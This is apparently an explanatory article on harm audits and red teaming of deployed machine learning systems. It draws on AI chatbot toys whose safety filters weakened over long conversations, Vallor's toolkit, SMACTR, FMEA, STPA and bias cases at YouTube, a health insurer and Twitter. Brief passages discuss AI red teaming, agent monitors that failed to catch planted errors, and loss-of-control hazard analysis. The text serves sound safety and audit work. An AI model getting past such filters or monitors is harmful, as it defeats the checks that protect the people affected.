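# Red teaming and harm audits of deployed machine learning systems

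## What a harm audit is and where its questions come from

A harm audit is a scheduled review of a machine learning system that people already use. The reviewers look for ways the system could hurt someone, including people who have never used it. They try to cause the harm themselves, or describe in writing how someone else would, before complaints arrive. A company can audit its own product, and consumer groups, journalists and regulators can also audit it, usually with less access. The term "harm audit" is not standard, and people also call much of the same work AI red teaming, ethical risk assessment or algorithm auditing.

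The chatbot toys on sale before Christmas 2026 are a convenient example. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that surveys the toy market every year, tested seven of them for its November report. Two of them, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, gave sexually explicit answers and told the testers where to find dangerous objects, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The $120 panda gave a ten-point list of places to look for knives. Both toys' safety filters became less reliable as the conversation went on. By 3 December Amazon had removed toys from at least eight brands, according to Fairplay, one of the advocacy groups that had asked for the removal (Giella, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, 2026).

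An auditor would ask the panda's makers three questions, starting with whose interests they assumed without checking. The person who buys a toy is not the one who talks to it, and a small child can't write a product review. Amazon says that brands need its approval before selling AI toys, and Fairplay, raising much the same point, wants child development experts involved in designing that process.

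The auditor next asks who might abuse the toy or steal something from it. The obvious target is data. *Experts warns AI toy apps for kids are tracking users* (Amir, 2026) reported that the apps behind such toys collect children's personal data and might hold more permissions than they should. The auditor also asks what the toy rewards. If a maker judges a toy by how long a child keeps talking to it, the maker is encouraging the long conversations in which the filters slipped. That makers use this measure is a conjecture, and an auditor would have to ask to see their dashboards to check it.

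None of this is unusual, yet in many cases nobody seems to have checked. Mortimer (2026) reported in *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* that at least 28 AI chatbot toys were on sale in Britain with no evidence of safety testing.

### Vallor's toolkit

All three questions are adapted from the *Ethical Toolkit*, which the philosopher Shannon Vallor wrote for the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University in June 2018. The investment firm Omidyar Network paid for the work. Its announcement that August, *Ethics in Tech* (2018), mentions a workshop at X, part of Google's parent company Alphabet, that piloted some of the materials.

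The seven tools are sweeping for ethical risks, holding pre-mortems and post-mortems on whole projects, expanding the circle of people whose interests count, reasoning from earlier cases, remembering the good the work is meant to do, thinking about "the terrible people", and closing the loop so that the team uses what it learns after release in the next design.

The question about assumed interests comes from Vallor's tool for expanding the circle, which has design teams name the people whose values and skills they have "simply assumed, rather than actually consulted". The question of who will want to "abuse, steal, misinterpret, hack, destroy, or weaponize" the product comes from the tool on terrible people. So does the question about rewards, but an auditor needs a broader version of it, because Vallor's covers only the openings that a design creates for terrible people. A system can also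 reward ordinary people for behaving badly, and reward its owner for letting them. Vallor comes close to this point elsewhere, in the story of a game company whose design unintentionally encouraged antisocial play, and in a warning that high user engagement is no measure of ethical impact.

These questions become an audit by analogy with penetration testing, in which a company pays people to try to break into its computers. A sensible company repeats the test the next year whether or not the testers got in. Vallor wants teams to look for ethical risks in the same way, on a schedule, assuming that the last round missed something and rewarding whoever spots a new risk. A sweep that finds nothing is good news, but the team should still carry out the next one.

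The reasoning is sound, since a clean result means that these particular people, with the ideas they had that week, found no way in. But the analogy is weaker in another respect. A penetration tester who gets in knows the attempt has worked, while an ethical risk sweep gives no such signal. The team has to argue about which risks are trivial, urgent, or remote but too serious to ignore, and a team whose members all share one background can end up agreeing on an empty list. Vallor therefore requires outside input at some point in a staged schedule that runs from the first proposal to the period after shipping.

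In the Omidyar Network announcement, Vallor compared ethical issues to birds because groups spot them more easily than individuals do, and people who have learned to look see them everywhere. If so, trained groups should be good at finding issues, though their lists may be long. It is harder to tell how well the method works in practice, because the companies in the toolkit's examples, lettered A to G, are fictional and tend to learn the right lesson.

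### How the toolkit reached machine learning

Vallor wrote for engineers and designers in general, and Rachel Thomas brought the toolkit to people who train models. Thomas co-founded fast.ai, which teaches deep learning online for free, and was the first head of the University of San Francisco's Center for Applied Data Ethics. Thomas recommended the toolkit on the fast.ai blog, as the Markkula Center records in *Doing Data Science for Good, Responsibly*. The ethics chapter that Thomas co-wrote for Howard and Gugger's *Deep Learning for Coders with fastai and PyTorch* (2020) includes three of the seven tools: scheduled sweeps, the wider circle and the terrible people.

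A free course followed in August 2020. Thomas announced it in *Applied Data Ethics, a new free course* (2020), and it includes a lesson on the toolkit as a set of workplace practices. fast.ai's main deep learning course links to it from a bonus lesson on data ethics. University teachers also use the toolkit. The January 2025 slides for Pomona College's *AI Ethics* cover four of the tools, and some of the student projects must include an "ethical sweep" at set milestones.

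Unlike a general design toolkit, the fast.ai chapter also explained how a model can do damage while doing exactly what its builders trained it to do. One example is YouTube's recommender, which engineers had built to increase watch time. *Data Ethics* (2020) retells a New York Times report about a mother whose ten-year-old daughter had uploaded a video of herself and a friend playing in a backyard pool. The video reached 400,000 views. The recommender had begun offering it to people who watched other videos of partially clothed children.

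Nobody at Google planned this, but the system was collecting material for people who would abuse it, and the metric counted each of those views as a success. The families in the videos had not been consulted. A penetration test of YouTube's servers would not have found this problem, because nobody had broken in.

### Red teams, from war games to chatbots

The harm audit's second ancestor is the red team. The team colours come from Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), the US military was using the term "red team" by the 1960s for a team that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour while a blue team played the United States.

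Besides people to imitate an enemy, armies and intelligence services came to want people whose job was to contradict their own side. After the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Israeli intelligence set up a unit called Ipcha Mistabra ("the opposite side") to challenge prevailing assumptions. The US Army began teaching officers to do something similar at Fort Leavenworth after its own intelligence failures.

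Computer security mostly adopted red teaming's practice of imitating an adversary. The National Security Agency had red teams assessing classified systems in the 1980s, and in the 1990s companies hired "tiger teams" for similar work. Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, started a computer red team in 1996 and had it test the systems of large corporations and government agencies. "We found specific weaknesses in every system," the team's leader, Ruth Duggan, reported in Sandia's *Keep telling yourself*.

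Majumdar and colleagues recall that when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term "red teaming" unless they had a military or security background. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red teaming exercise to date, and in October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that mentions red teaming eight times.

The meaning of "red teaming" broadened as the term spread. Feffer and colleagues compared six exercises on generative AI models and found little agreement about what the testers were looking for, who should take part or what to publish afterwards. The organisers of only three exercises shared specific examples of harmful behaviour. The lexicon on ai.mil, a US defence website, describes AI red teaming as an "evolving term" for any of a number of exercises. In *What does AI red teaming actually mean*, the Georgetown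 research centre CSET objects that people use the term for all AI testing when it is one phase of it.

Majumdar and colleagues make a different criticism, which matters more for harm audits. They think AI companies have kept the part of red teaming that attacks a system to find its flaws and dropped the part that questions the project's assumptions. They would focus on whether a system works for people's interests and whether it could work against them, two questions close to Vallor's.

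### Audit, red team, penetration test, benchmark

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines three related terms in its glossary. An *audit* is a systematic, independent and documented process for gathering evidence and judging how far something meets set criteria. The organisation itself or an outsider may run it. In *penetration testing*, assessors try to defeat a system's security features, typically under specific constraints. A *red team* is an authorised group that imitates a potential adversary's attack on an organisation to show the defenders what a successful attack would do and which defences work.

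NIST still defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as a structured search for an AI system's flaws and weak points, often in a controlled setting and with the developers' help. This was the opening sentence of the definition in the 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The sentence does not mention an organisation under attack or the imitation of an enemy.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. Testers run it the same way on every system so they can compare the scores.

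In a benchmark, the panda would be asked the same two hundred questions as every other talking toy in the shop. A penetration tester would try to get into the server that holds the children's recordings. A red team might play a stranger trying to reach a child through the toy by any route that works, while the company's security staff try to notice. An auditor would check whether the company had followed the children's privacy rules.

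Some security specialists insist that a red team is not an audit. Feffer and colleagues trace the phrase to Wood and Duggan, who worked on red teaming at Sandia and warned that people who mistake the exercise for an audit may share less about possible vulnerabilities. An engineer who expects to be graded has reason to keep quiet about weaknesses that only insiders know of, which are the ones the red team most needs to hear about.

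Security audits and red teams also differ in purpose. Sandia's *Assessment Choices*, a guide for prospective clients, recommends an audit to those who want to know whether they comply with a standard, and a red team to those who face capable or adaptive adversaries and have a custom or critical system to protect. An attacker does not care which criteria the defender has met. The warning about secrecy is based on practitioners' experience rather than measurement. Wood and Duggan's *Red Teaming of Advanced Information Assurance Concepts* (1999) draws on five projects.

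A harm audit has an audit's schedule and paperwork, but its reviewers need the candour that audits discourage. Vallor proposes crediting people in their performance reviews for the risks they raise, and running post-mortems without blame, as hospitals often do. This probably helps inside a company, but a review that nobody can fail gives outsiders nothing to hold the company to.

### Why one review is not enough

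Wood and Duggan thought red teaming was especially useful during development, when designers can still easily change the system. Majumdar and colleagues likewise criticize AI companies for testing systems after they have built them. The criticism is fair, since a toy maker, for example, can fix a filter more cheaply before the toy ships. But no team can finish red teaming before launch, because the system and its uses keep changing.

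A system can attract users it wasn't designed for. In one of Vallor's invented cases, the designers of an app for young autistic people realise that people with general social anxiety may adopt it. People also find new uses for systems, sometimes terrible ones. Thomas gives the example of US officials using census data in the Second World War to round up Japanese Americans for internment.

The model changes too. Feffer and colleagues begin their list of questions for red teamers with which version of the model is being tested, including any fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), and which guardrails are already in place. If a company rents its model, the supplier may replace it without any change to the company's own code, and last year's findings would then describe a system that is no longer in use.

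A system can drift even without a new model or an attacker. The fast.ai chapter includes such a case from Aurélien Géron, who led YouTube's video classification team from 2013 to 2016. The classifier judged a video's topic partly by its channel, and the channel's topic partly by its videos. Descriptions often name the camera, so a few videos on a cooking channel, for example, could be labelled "photography", which could shift the channel's label and then the labels of later videos. The fix was to classify each video both with and without the channel signal, and to use only the result without it when labelling channels. A test on launch day would have found little, because the error grows with use.

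A product's surroundings also change. Vallor argues that a product that is soundly designed at launch may be unethical two years later, and compares technology to narcotic painkillers, which do good under close medical supervision and great harm in a market of pill mills. PIRG first included AI toys in its survey in 2025 and tested a new batch in 2026. When Amazon cleared its listings of the toys this December, Fairplay told Giella that the company had missed a few.

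## The review cycle from scope to repair

Vallor tells teams what to ask but says less about what to write down, and a review without records is hard to repeat. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) give fuller instructions in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. Most of them worked at Google, and they designed an audit that a company's own staff could run on its AI products. Its five stages are scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection, and their initials form its name, SMACTR. Raji and colleagues describe the process as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical".

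The stages of this review cycle were written mainly for audits before launch. Reviewers of a system already in use can follow the same stages, and they can also examine complaints, logs and past versions.

Raji and colleagues illustrate the stages with Company X, an imaginary consultancy that builds AI for clients and has adopted transparency, fairness, safety, accountability and privacy as its principles. One client, Happy-Go-Lucky, Inc., wants photo booths that take the picture when the customer smiles. Another wants a child-abuse screening tool like those real agencies have tried.

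### Scoping and mapping

Scoping starts from the product team's requirements and the company's statement of principles. At this stage the auditors study what the system is for and what happened when the company or its competitors built something similar, but do little with the system itself. They then write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment, which covers how the system could harm people's health, rights and communities and how severe each harm would be in this setting. Because developers often can't see their own assumptions, Raji and colleagues want independent experts and members of marginalised groups to take part in the ethical review.

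The booth's list is short, and little on it is worse than annoying or excluding a customer, while the screening tool's list includes the death of a child and the break-up of a family.

Reviewers are unlikely to test for a harm that nobody thought of during scoping. They also judge the system against the company's own AI principles, and Raji and colleagues acknowledge that critics find such principles vague.

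In the mapping stage, the auditors find out how the system was developed. They interview engineers and managers, read the files on earlier versions, and draw a map of the development process. They also produce a "stakeholder map" of who inside the company worked on the product and who is helping with the audit. The name is misleading for readers of Vallor, because a team could complete the map without considering a single parent or child. The map is still useful for identifying who can make the repairs.

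The interviewers look closely at what the product's metrics leave out. A false alarm from the screening tool adds work for an overloaded staff and may separate a family that could have recovered, while a miss may leave a child injured or dead. Whoever sets the threshold trades one error against the other, and Raji and colleagues argue that nobody can do that without stating what the organisation values. In the booth's case, the auditors notice that the failures affect particular customers, such as autistic people and those whose culture discourages smiling in a formal photograph.

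Mapping is hard because each decision may have looked sensible to the person who made it. The engineer who chose the dataset and the one who chose the threshold may never have met. The auditors therefore use the FMEA method described below to start a list of possible failures across the whole system.

### Documents and tests

Next, the auditors collect the records that the product team should have kept. The most important are the *model card* and the *datasheet*. A model card describes how the team built a model, what it is for and how well it works for different groups of people. A datasheet documents a dataset in the same way, including how the data was collected.

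These records are often scattered or missing. The auditors can have the team write them retrospectively or do it themselves, but a datasheet written for an auditor is weaker evidence of what the builders knew during development. The auditors' own document at this stage is a checklist, which people can complete without thinking carefully about each item. Raji and colleagues suggest asking engineers to describe how they assessed a risk instead of asking yes/no questions.

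One possible misuse listed in the booth's model card is treating a smile as proof that the customer is happy. The booth's datasheet shows that only about 22% of the people in CelebA, the set of face photographs used for the detector, are over 46, so an auditor could reasonably start testing with older customers.

The auditors do most of the testing themselves, starting with the failures that rank highest on their list. They feed the smile detector images designed to confuse it and find that it works less well for some under-represented groups. For the screening tool, they invent family profiles and vary details that correlate with race or income to see whether the scores change.

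The auditors record the test results along with a chart that rates each risk high, mid or low by its likelihood and severity. The likelihood ratings need care because Raji and colleagues estimate them from how often a failure occurs in adversarial testing, where testers pick inputs they expect to cause trouble. The failure rate in testing may be far above the rate in ordinary use, or below it if customers do things the testers never thought of.

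### Repairing the booth, cancelling the tool

In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the company's principles and work with engineers to write a plan for reducing the risks. Everything goes into a design history file, an idea borrowed from medical device makers, who must keep evidence that they followed their own procedures. A summary report goes to management.

Company X could repair the photo booth by retraining the detector on more varied faces and treating a smile as a popular pose instead of a sign of feeling. It could also leave the smile trigger off until a customer turns it on, and explain what happens to the face data. Leaving the trigger off by default may be the best of these repairs, because it needs no progress in machine learning and customers whose smiles the detector misses can ignore the feature.

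Raji and colleagues give no such list for the screening tool. They say the company may stall or cancel the project while it considers whether the use is acceptable at all, and whether this team could make the repairs such a risky setting requires.

Raji and colleagues don't offer a rule for deciding, though engineers will want to know how close to equal a classifier's accuracy across groups has to be. They note that safety engineers usually define a tolerable level of risk, and suggest that ethics could develop something similar. Until it does, the company's own employees have to use their judgement. The decision is harder still when a tool is already in use, because caseworkers may have come to depend on it.

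### Scoring failures with FMEA

The auditors' list of failures comes from failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). The US military set out the method in 1949, and Ford brought it into the car industry in the 1970s, according to the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022). *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual steps. Analysts list each of the system's functions, then the ways each could go wrong, called *failure modes*. For each failure mode, they record the effect, the cause and anything that might catch it.

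A row for the photo booth might record that the camera fails to fire for a customer with an unusual smile. The customer leaves without a photograph, the cause is narrow training data, and the only control is customer complaints.

The analysts then give each failure mode three scores from 1 to 10, for severity, for how often it occurs and for how hard it is to detect. Multiplying them gives the risk priority number, or RPN:

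RPN = severity × occurrence × difficulty of detection

The result lies between 1 and 1,000, and the team addresses the failures with the highest scores first. A 10 for detection means that the failure will probably go unnoticed. This scale is easy to reverse by mistake, and Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) printed it the other way round in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, which would rank the hardest-to-detect failures lower.

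Multiplication causes worse trouble than that. Here are two invented failures of the screening tool, with invented scores:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool crashes and an urgent report about a child waits overnight | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| The tool lists the same family twice | 4 | 5 | 5 | 100 |

A team that trusts the RPN will fix the duplicates first. It may never get to the crash, because many teams review only failures that score above some cut-off. *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy*, for example, selected failures scoring 100 or more for further evaluation. Under that rule, the team would review the duplicate entry but not the child's unread report.

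Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, explain that the scores are ranks, so multiplying them to get a risk priority number (RPN) gives a product with no clear meaning. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur, and an RPN of 60, 72 or 120 can each come from 24 different combinations of scores.

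A one-point increase in severity can also raise the RPN more for a mild failure than for a serious one. Two failures scored 3 × 8 × 8 and 8 × 3 × 8 both have an RPN of 192, but one more point of severity raises the milder failure to 256 and the more serious one to only 216.

The occurrence scale also fits machine learning poorly. In *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022), the top rating, "failures inevitable", covers every frequency above 5%. That may suit hospital hardware, but a smile detector could easily fail for more than 5% of the customers in some group, and failure rates of 6% and 40% would get the same score. The paper also describes the scoring as subjective, since reliable data are often missing.

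The obvious remedy is to sort by severity first. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) do roughly this for AI agents that process financial documents in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*. They borrow four severity levels from a US military safety standard and send everything in the top two to a person, so multiplying severity by likelihood can't hide a rare catastrophe. In their trial, software tracked 10,210 lesser findings and people had to look at 243.

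That is a manageable number. But most of the team work for Reins AI, and the documents were synthetic. Sorting by severity also helps only with failures that a person or a monitor has noticed. Here the monitors failed to tell documents with planted errors from clean ones, because faults in how the system's parts fitted together hid the difference.

Experts miss failures as well, including obvious ones. Shebl and colleagues had two teams of English hospital staff list what could go wrong in their hospitals' use of two antibiotics, then compared the lists with three years of incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, nine were of kinds that the teams had not listed, and seven of those nine were missed doses, the most commonly reported failure. The sample is small and staff don't report everything, but the teams still overlooked a basic failure in a process they knew well. An audit team should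 therefore read the complaints about a system before relying on its own list of possible failures.

### Failures that no single part causes

FMEA examines a system's components separately, so it is poor at finding harm that arises from their interactions. The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* makes the stronger claim that FMEA cannot detect complex ethical failures at the level of the whole system. One response is to broaden the types of failure it covers. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) extends FMEA to human and organisational problems, such as unclear escalation paths and weak control over changes.

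Another response is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed for complex engineered systems. Analysts begin with *losses*, meaning anything people value that they could lose because of the system. They then diagram who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. For every control action, they ask what would happen if the controller left it out, did it wrongly or did it at the wrong time. Finally, they work out how each of these could happen. They don't need to estimate probabilities.

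Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tried STPA on three machine learning systems. One was a Dutch project to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in premature babies. Even if an audit of the model alone found its accuracy acceptable, a baby could still die because a doctor trusted a wrong alert or misread a correct one.

The diagram also depends on the hospital's rules. Doctors are in control if they may ignore the alert, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the model in effect controls them, whatever the manual calls it. The same would be true of the child-abuse tool if an agency required an investigation above a certain score.

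In 2023, Rismani and colleagues compared failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) with system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) on a product that generates images from text. They interviewed eight people who build or evaluate such systems and held workshops with 15 artists who use them. They then applied both methods to the preparation of training data, the assembly of the product and its use by a film-maker. Each analysis of one stage took the lead analyst 10 to 12 hours. Over the three stages, FMEA yielded 47 failure modes and STPA yielded 47 unsafe control actions.

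FMEA and STPA differed more in what they found. FMEA was good at going through a process step by step. It led the analysts to a filter that was meant to remove text in other languages but could also delete new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups. STPA also found that problem, along with several that examining the filters would not have revealed. In one, the responsible-AI team sends its filtering requirements to the product team too late for anyone to use them.

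These were illustrations by researchers who had no record of actual failures to check against, so they show that the methods produce plausible lists but not how many real harms the lists would catch. The best evidence of a practical benefit concerns reliability at Google, and it is second-hand. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) reports that two Google engineers worked part-time for five months on an STPA pilot and identified defects whose earlier discovery, by Google's own estimate, "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

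Researchers have recently begun to apply STPA to the most capable AI models. According to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), the method is appealing partly because it can deal with hazards from an AI that, like YouTube's recommender, works exactly as trained. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses STPA to derive safety requirements, including that safeguards must always match the deployed model's actual capabilities. If those capabilities exceed what the safeguards can handle, the operator must notice and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model.

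### When to review again

In Vallor's staged schedule, Company A, a fictional maker of wearable health devices, sweeps for ethical risks at the proposal, the prototype, the beta test and the quality checks after shipping. Each sweep builds on the previous sweep's record, which includes even trivial risks, and the project manager has to monitor and reduce any risk that remains significant.

Three of the four checkpoints come before anyone has bought the product, and Vallor doesn't say how often to repeat the last one, which comes after release. A harm audit has to repeat that check regularly. A yearly check would catch slow changes such as the drift in YouTube's video classifier, which no single event would have revealed.

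Yearly reviews are too infrequent to keep up with sudden changes, so the team also needs a list of events that trigger an early review. Rismani and colleagues recommend updating both FMEA and STPA after a significant change to the system, an unexpected failure, a near miss or relevant new research. Their 2024 work adds a kind of hazard they consider specific to AI, in which existing safeguards no longer suffice after retraining, an update or wider use. A workable list would include a new model version (even one that a supplier installs), a new feature, a new group of users and any incident. For example, a smile-triggered photo booth moved to a passport office would need a new review and probably a different trigger, because passport photos generally require a neutral expression.

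In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, Färlin‐Helin, Narsakka and colleagues (2026) describe introducing FMEA as an optional review in the children's department of a Finnish university hospital. Staff proposed 19 topics in six months and completed reviews of eight. Four of the eight concerned a new process, three a recent change and only one a reported adverse event.

Seven of the 11 abandoned reviews failed for lack of time, although the completed ones took only two to four hours each. In three more cases, the person responsible didn't think a review was necessary. That person always had the final say, so they could skip a review to avoid unwelcome findings. A fixed schedule, if enforced, takes the decision away from whoever runs the process, and some laws now require audits partly for this reason.

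### Owners, retests and complaints

Each finding also needs someone responsible for acting on it. When Vallor's fictional game company held its post-mortem, it learned that its staff had foreseen all the ethical problems at several points during development, but nobody dealt with them because the creative, technical and marketing teams communicated poorly.

Rismani and colleagues found similar trouble when they interviewed 30 people who manage social and ethical risks at six technology companies. One product manager couldn't say whether researchers or product managers were responsible for checking that a test dataset was representative. Other interviewees pointed out that the team assessing a component may have no power to act on what it finds. Most interviewees liked the structure of FMEA and STPA, though they had heard only a five-minute introduction to each. Many doubted that their employers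 would accommodate either method.

The owner should therefore be a named person with authority over the part that failed. In Finland the teams planned 52 corrective actions and named someone for each. They consulted people outside the team before naming them. This matters because an owner who learns of the job from a spreadsheet is unlikely to do it.

Someone has to test the system again after the repair. Färlin‐Helin and colleagues note that hospital studies of FMEA usually recommend corrective actions but seldom report whether failures became less common. The photo-booth story has the same gap. Company X approves the product once it has made the changes, and no stage of SMACTR requires the auditors to rerun the failed tests on the retrained detector.

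After engineers repair a face detector, the auditors should retest the fault and repeat the tests that the old version passed. Raji and colleagues mention a rule of thumb among machine learning engineers, "Change Anything Change Everything", which holds that nobody can improve one behaviour in isolation because a model mixes all its data together. Adding older people's faces to the training set, for example, might make the detector worse at detecting children's. The auditors also need some fresh examples, in case the engineers trained on the ones that exposed the fault. They can then score the failure again and either close the finding or leave it open.

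Even a careful team will miss problems that the people affected by a system notice at once. The practitioners Rismani and colleagues interviewed knew of no rigorous way to discover social harms after launch unless users, journalists or outside auditors reported them. Vallor's "closing the loop" step calls for channels to collect such reports from users and everyone else the product affects, and for someone accountable for acting on them.

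In Vallor's example, local aid groups tell Company G that people are using its newest product to organise violence against an ethnic minority in a remote region. The report reaches a quality-control manager who has the training and the authority to respond. A vice-president has the team suspend the feature in that region. The company then retests by asking the aid groups, who are closest to the harm, to confirm that the violence can no longer spread that way.

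This works because the aid groups know which product is involved and how to reach its maker. A customer whom the photo booth does not respond to is in much the same position and can complain to its owner. But a family that the screening tool has wrongly flagged may not know that a score exists, so the agency would have to tell them about it before they could report anything.

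## Finding whose interests were assumed

Auditors have to look for the affected people who will never complain. Vallor's tool for expanding the circle has six questions for finding them: whose interests the team has assumed, whom the product affects directly, whom it affects indirectly, who might use it in ways nobody planned, whom it puts at serious risk, and who would never buy it but may have strong opinions about it. Vallor also asks how the team learned what these people want, and whether it asked them.

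A team can answer all six in a pleasant meeting and have nothing to check afterwards. It is better to write a list with a row for each group, recording what the team believes the group wants, whether anyone asked, and how to find out if the belief is wrong. Part of the list for the AI panda might look like this, with invented entries:

| Who | What the team believes | Did anyone ask? | How to test it |
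|---|---|---|---|
| Parents who buy the toy | They want it to keep a child busy | Yes, 40 buyers in a survey | Ask again after a month of use |
| The child | Children enjoy long conversations with it | No | Watch children play, with a child development expert present |
| A friend who visits and talks to it | The friend's family won't mind the recording | No | Ask some parents who don't own one |
| An elderly person whose family buys one for company | Nobody thought of this user | No | Search reviews and support messages for adult users |

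A "no" in the third column means that the belief is a guess, though it may still be right. The team should word each guess so that evidence could disprove it. An afternoon's evidence might disprove "children stop talking to it when they are tired", but almost nothing would disprove "children love the panda". A "yes" needs some detail too, because otherwise a team can fill the whole column with "yes" after speaking to one friendly focus group. The team can then start with the guesses that would do the most damage if they were wrong.

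In Vallor's invented example of an app for young autistic people, none of the designers is autistic, and they assume that autistic people would welcome the help. They invite activists and care professionals, who explain that many autistic people don't see autism as a problem for technology to solve and would rather other people became more accommodating. The designers also discover that some of what they knew about autism came from films and television. They go ahead with the app because the conversations reveal some common difficulties it could ease, but they keep consulting.

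Consultation should work this way, but the people affected may not know enough to spot the mistake, or may spot it and be unable to get it corrected.

### When cost stood in for need

Many American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so software scores patients to help decide who gets one. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used product at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients scoring above the 97th percentile for its programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

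The researchers had the scores, insurance claims and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. They compared people with the same score and found that the Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function.

The developers had left race out of the inputs. The problem was that they had trained the model to predict how much each patient would cost the following year. Sicker patients usually cost more, but Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate forecast of spending understated how much care Black patients needed. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including poverty, distrust of doctors, and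 doctors' attitudes.

Anyone who had checked the scores against costs would have passed the product, because Black and White patients in the top 5% of scores went on to have similar average costs, $35,541 and $34,059. In the terms of the list above, the developers believed that the patients with the greatest needs were the ones with the largest bills. Asking patients would probably not have exposed the mistake, since many didn't know that such scores existed. The researchers found it by comparing the scores with a second measure of need.

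To estimate the damage, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. People usually quote that figure, but the simulation used patients' actual health, which a hospital can't know in advance. Two models that the researchers trained in the same way on different targets are a better guide to what a repair could do. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

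The change has a price for whoever pays the bills. The highest-risk group accounted for 16.5% of all costs under the cost model and 12.1% under the illness model, so a hospital that mainly wants to find expensive patients has a reason to keep the old target. The list of stakeholders should include the hospital and the insurer, because their interests are the ones the developers served without having to think about it. (A proxy like cost can also give people bad incentives.)

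Doctors who reviewed the scores corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled in the programme, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients, confirmed the bias, and worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost. The new target reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same scores, by 84%. The researchers did this work unpaid and warned that other developers might not be as receptive. Their count of chronic conditions is also a proxy for health, because patients who rarely see a doctor have fewer chances to be diagnosed. If anything, this would make the measured gap smaller than the real one.

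### Twitter's cropped photographs

Twitter began using a model in 2018 to crop photographs for its timeline. The model predicted where a person would look first, and the software cropped the picture around that point. Before launch, according to Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), the company checked for bias by putting two faces from different groups, such as White and Black or male and female, in one image and noting which one the model picked. It did this 200 times for each pair of groups and found no bias.

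In September 2020 a doctoral student, Colin Madland, posted that Twitter kept cropping images to his white face instead of a Black colleague's. Thousands of people saw the thread, and many ran their own tests. Twitter then repeated its check on a larger scale. In *Image Cropping on Twitter*, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) took photographs of celebrities from Wikidata and ran 10,000 trials for each pair of groups.

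Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reports a bias this time, of eight percentage points from an even split in favour of women over men and four in favour of White people over Black people. The bias in favour of White people was seven points among women and two among men. The earlier test had only 200 trials. Chance alone can easily move the result of a test that size by seven points either way, so it would usually miss a bias of four.

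The preference for White men over Black men reversed when Yee and colleagues scored each photograph separately instead of placing two side by side. They suspect that lighter skin stood out against the dark backgrounds common in the photographs, though they call this speculative. Auditors should therefore test with pictures like the ones people post.

Users had also complained that the software cropped to women's bodies. Yee and colleagues looked at 100 pictures of each sex and found that the crop missed the head in at most three of each, usually because of something like the number on a sports shirt. The sample is small, but it suggests that a general tendency to crop to women's bodies was not the explanation.

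Twitter's researchers didn't think it would be enough for the model to pick every group equally often, because the people in the photographs would still have no say in how they appeared. Twitter had assumed that its users wanted software to choose the crop for them. In May 2021 it began showing standard photographs whole, after concluding that cropping was "a decision best made by people".

The audit covered only some of the groups that users had complained about. Yee and colleagues kept four groups, Black and White men and women, and dropped any with fewer than 100 photographs. That cutoff is statistically sensible, but it means the smallest groups never get tested. Yee later told Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021) that the paper was "pretty limited in scope" and had oversimplified race.

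So Twitter invited outsiders to find what it had missed. For a week that summer, anyone could study the code and submit an assessment of the harm it might do, competing for five cash prizes of $500 to $3,500. The team had eight entries a few hours before the deadline and about 32 by the next morning.

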